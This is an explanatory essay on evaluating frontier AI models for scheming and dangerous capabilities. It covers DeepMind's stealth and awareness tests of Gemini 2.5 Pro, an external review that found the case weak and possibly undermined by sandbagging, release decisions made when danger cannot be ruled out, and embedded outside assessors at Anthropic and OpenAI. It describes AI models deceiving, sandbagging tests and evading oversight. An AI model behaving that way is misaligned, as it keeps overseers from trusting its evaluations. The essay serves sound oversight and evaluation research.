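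*Gemini 2.5* reports results for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 attempts at each challenge. The model failed every attempt at eight of the 11 awareness challenges. By the rule of three, its success rate on each of those was probably below about 6% per attempt, at least with the prompts and tools DeepMind used. Its highest success rate on the other three was 42%. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth challenges, but about 44% and 35% on the other two, which was similar to human performance. DeepMind concluded that the model was not good enough at either awareness or stealth to reach the company's danger level.

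In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but found that the tests provided much less evidence than their number suggested.

Nine of the 11 awareness challenges tested essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth challenges meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. In real use, a model may get information from its memory, tools or instructions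 that it would otherwise have to work out.

The reviewers also found the argument circular. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have both the ability and a reason to do badly on a test of awareness. DeepMind can therefore treat a low score as a lack of awareness only by assuming that the model isn't aware enough to hide its awareness. DeepMind had acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but, according to the review, had not used any method to rule it out. This is a gap in the argument, although a model trying to hide its awareness would have had little reason to succeed 42% of the time on one challenge.

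Their broadest objection applies to any set of black-box tests. Safety engineers typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method can demonstrate that by black-box testing alone. The review gives no unit for this standard, and one failure in a billion hours is very different from one in a billion deployments. Clymer and colleagues use a far looser example, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over an entire deployment period. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably for this kind of AI.

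I find the attack on the premise about stealth less convincing.

The reviewers cite two accidents in which a single faulty change did enormous damage without any stealth. In 2024, an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. These cases show that ordinary oversight can miss a harmful change, but not that it would miss deliberate sabotage as easily. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm.

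Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's argument by the standard of a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. DeepMind had clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review includes no reply from the company. DeepMind had already listed several of the review's objections, including the small number of human comparisons and the chance that its tests were too hard or too specific.

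### Releasing a model when tests cannot rule out danger

For each danger level, DeepMind tests its models against a lower alert threshold. The gap between the two is supposed to be wide enough that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model developed before the next round of testing will reach the danger level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed DeepMind's alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In a new set of tests, it solved six of 12 challenges aimed at experienced security professionals. DeepMind judged that the model was still below the danger level but that a revised version might reach it within months, so it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. DeepMind had no dedicated test for another danger level, a substantial acceleration of AI research. It answered "likely no" on whether the model had reached that level, because the model had stayed below the alert threshold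 for a related ability.

In biology, some developers could no longer argue that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require its stricter ASL-3 protections, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

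A decision like this puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, so an inconclusive test leads to more protection. It also changes what evaluators have to test. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. Once they fail, a developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, and evaluators have to test those safeguards by trying to break them.

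The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, requires signatories to include an appropriate safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation in tests and for later improvements in the model, but the code does not fix its size. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside testing, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not specify what that means in practice.

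### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers went further and let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors.

Assessors with this access can examine parts of an inability argument that outsiders must take on trust, such as how hard the developer tried to elicit an ability and how its staff use the model. They can also start testing earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

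The OpenAI pilots are narrower than a search for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This work could help show whether a model is likely to sandbag, but it would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

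More access does not by itself make a negative result stronger. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The public also has to be able to judge what the assessors found. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that assessors keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. An early assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), fell short of this. The assessors could publish their main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered,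 but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.
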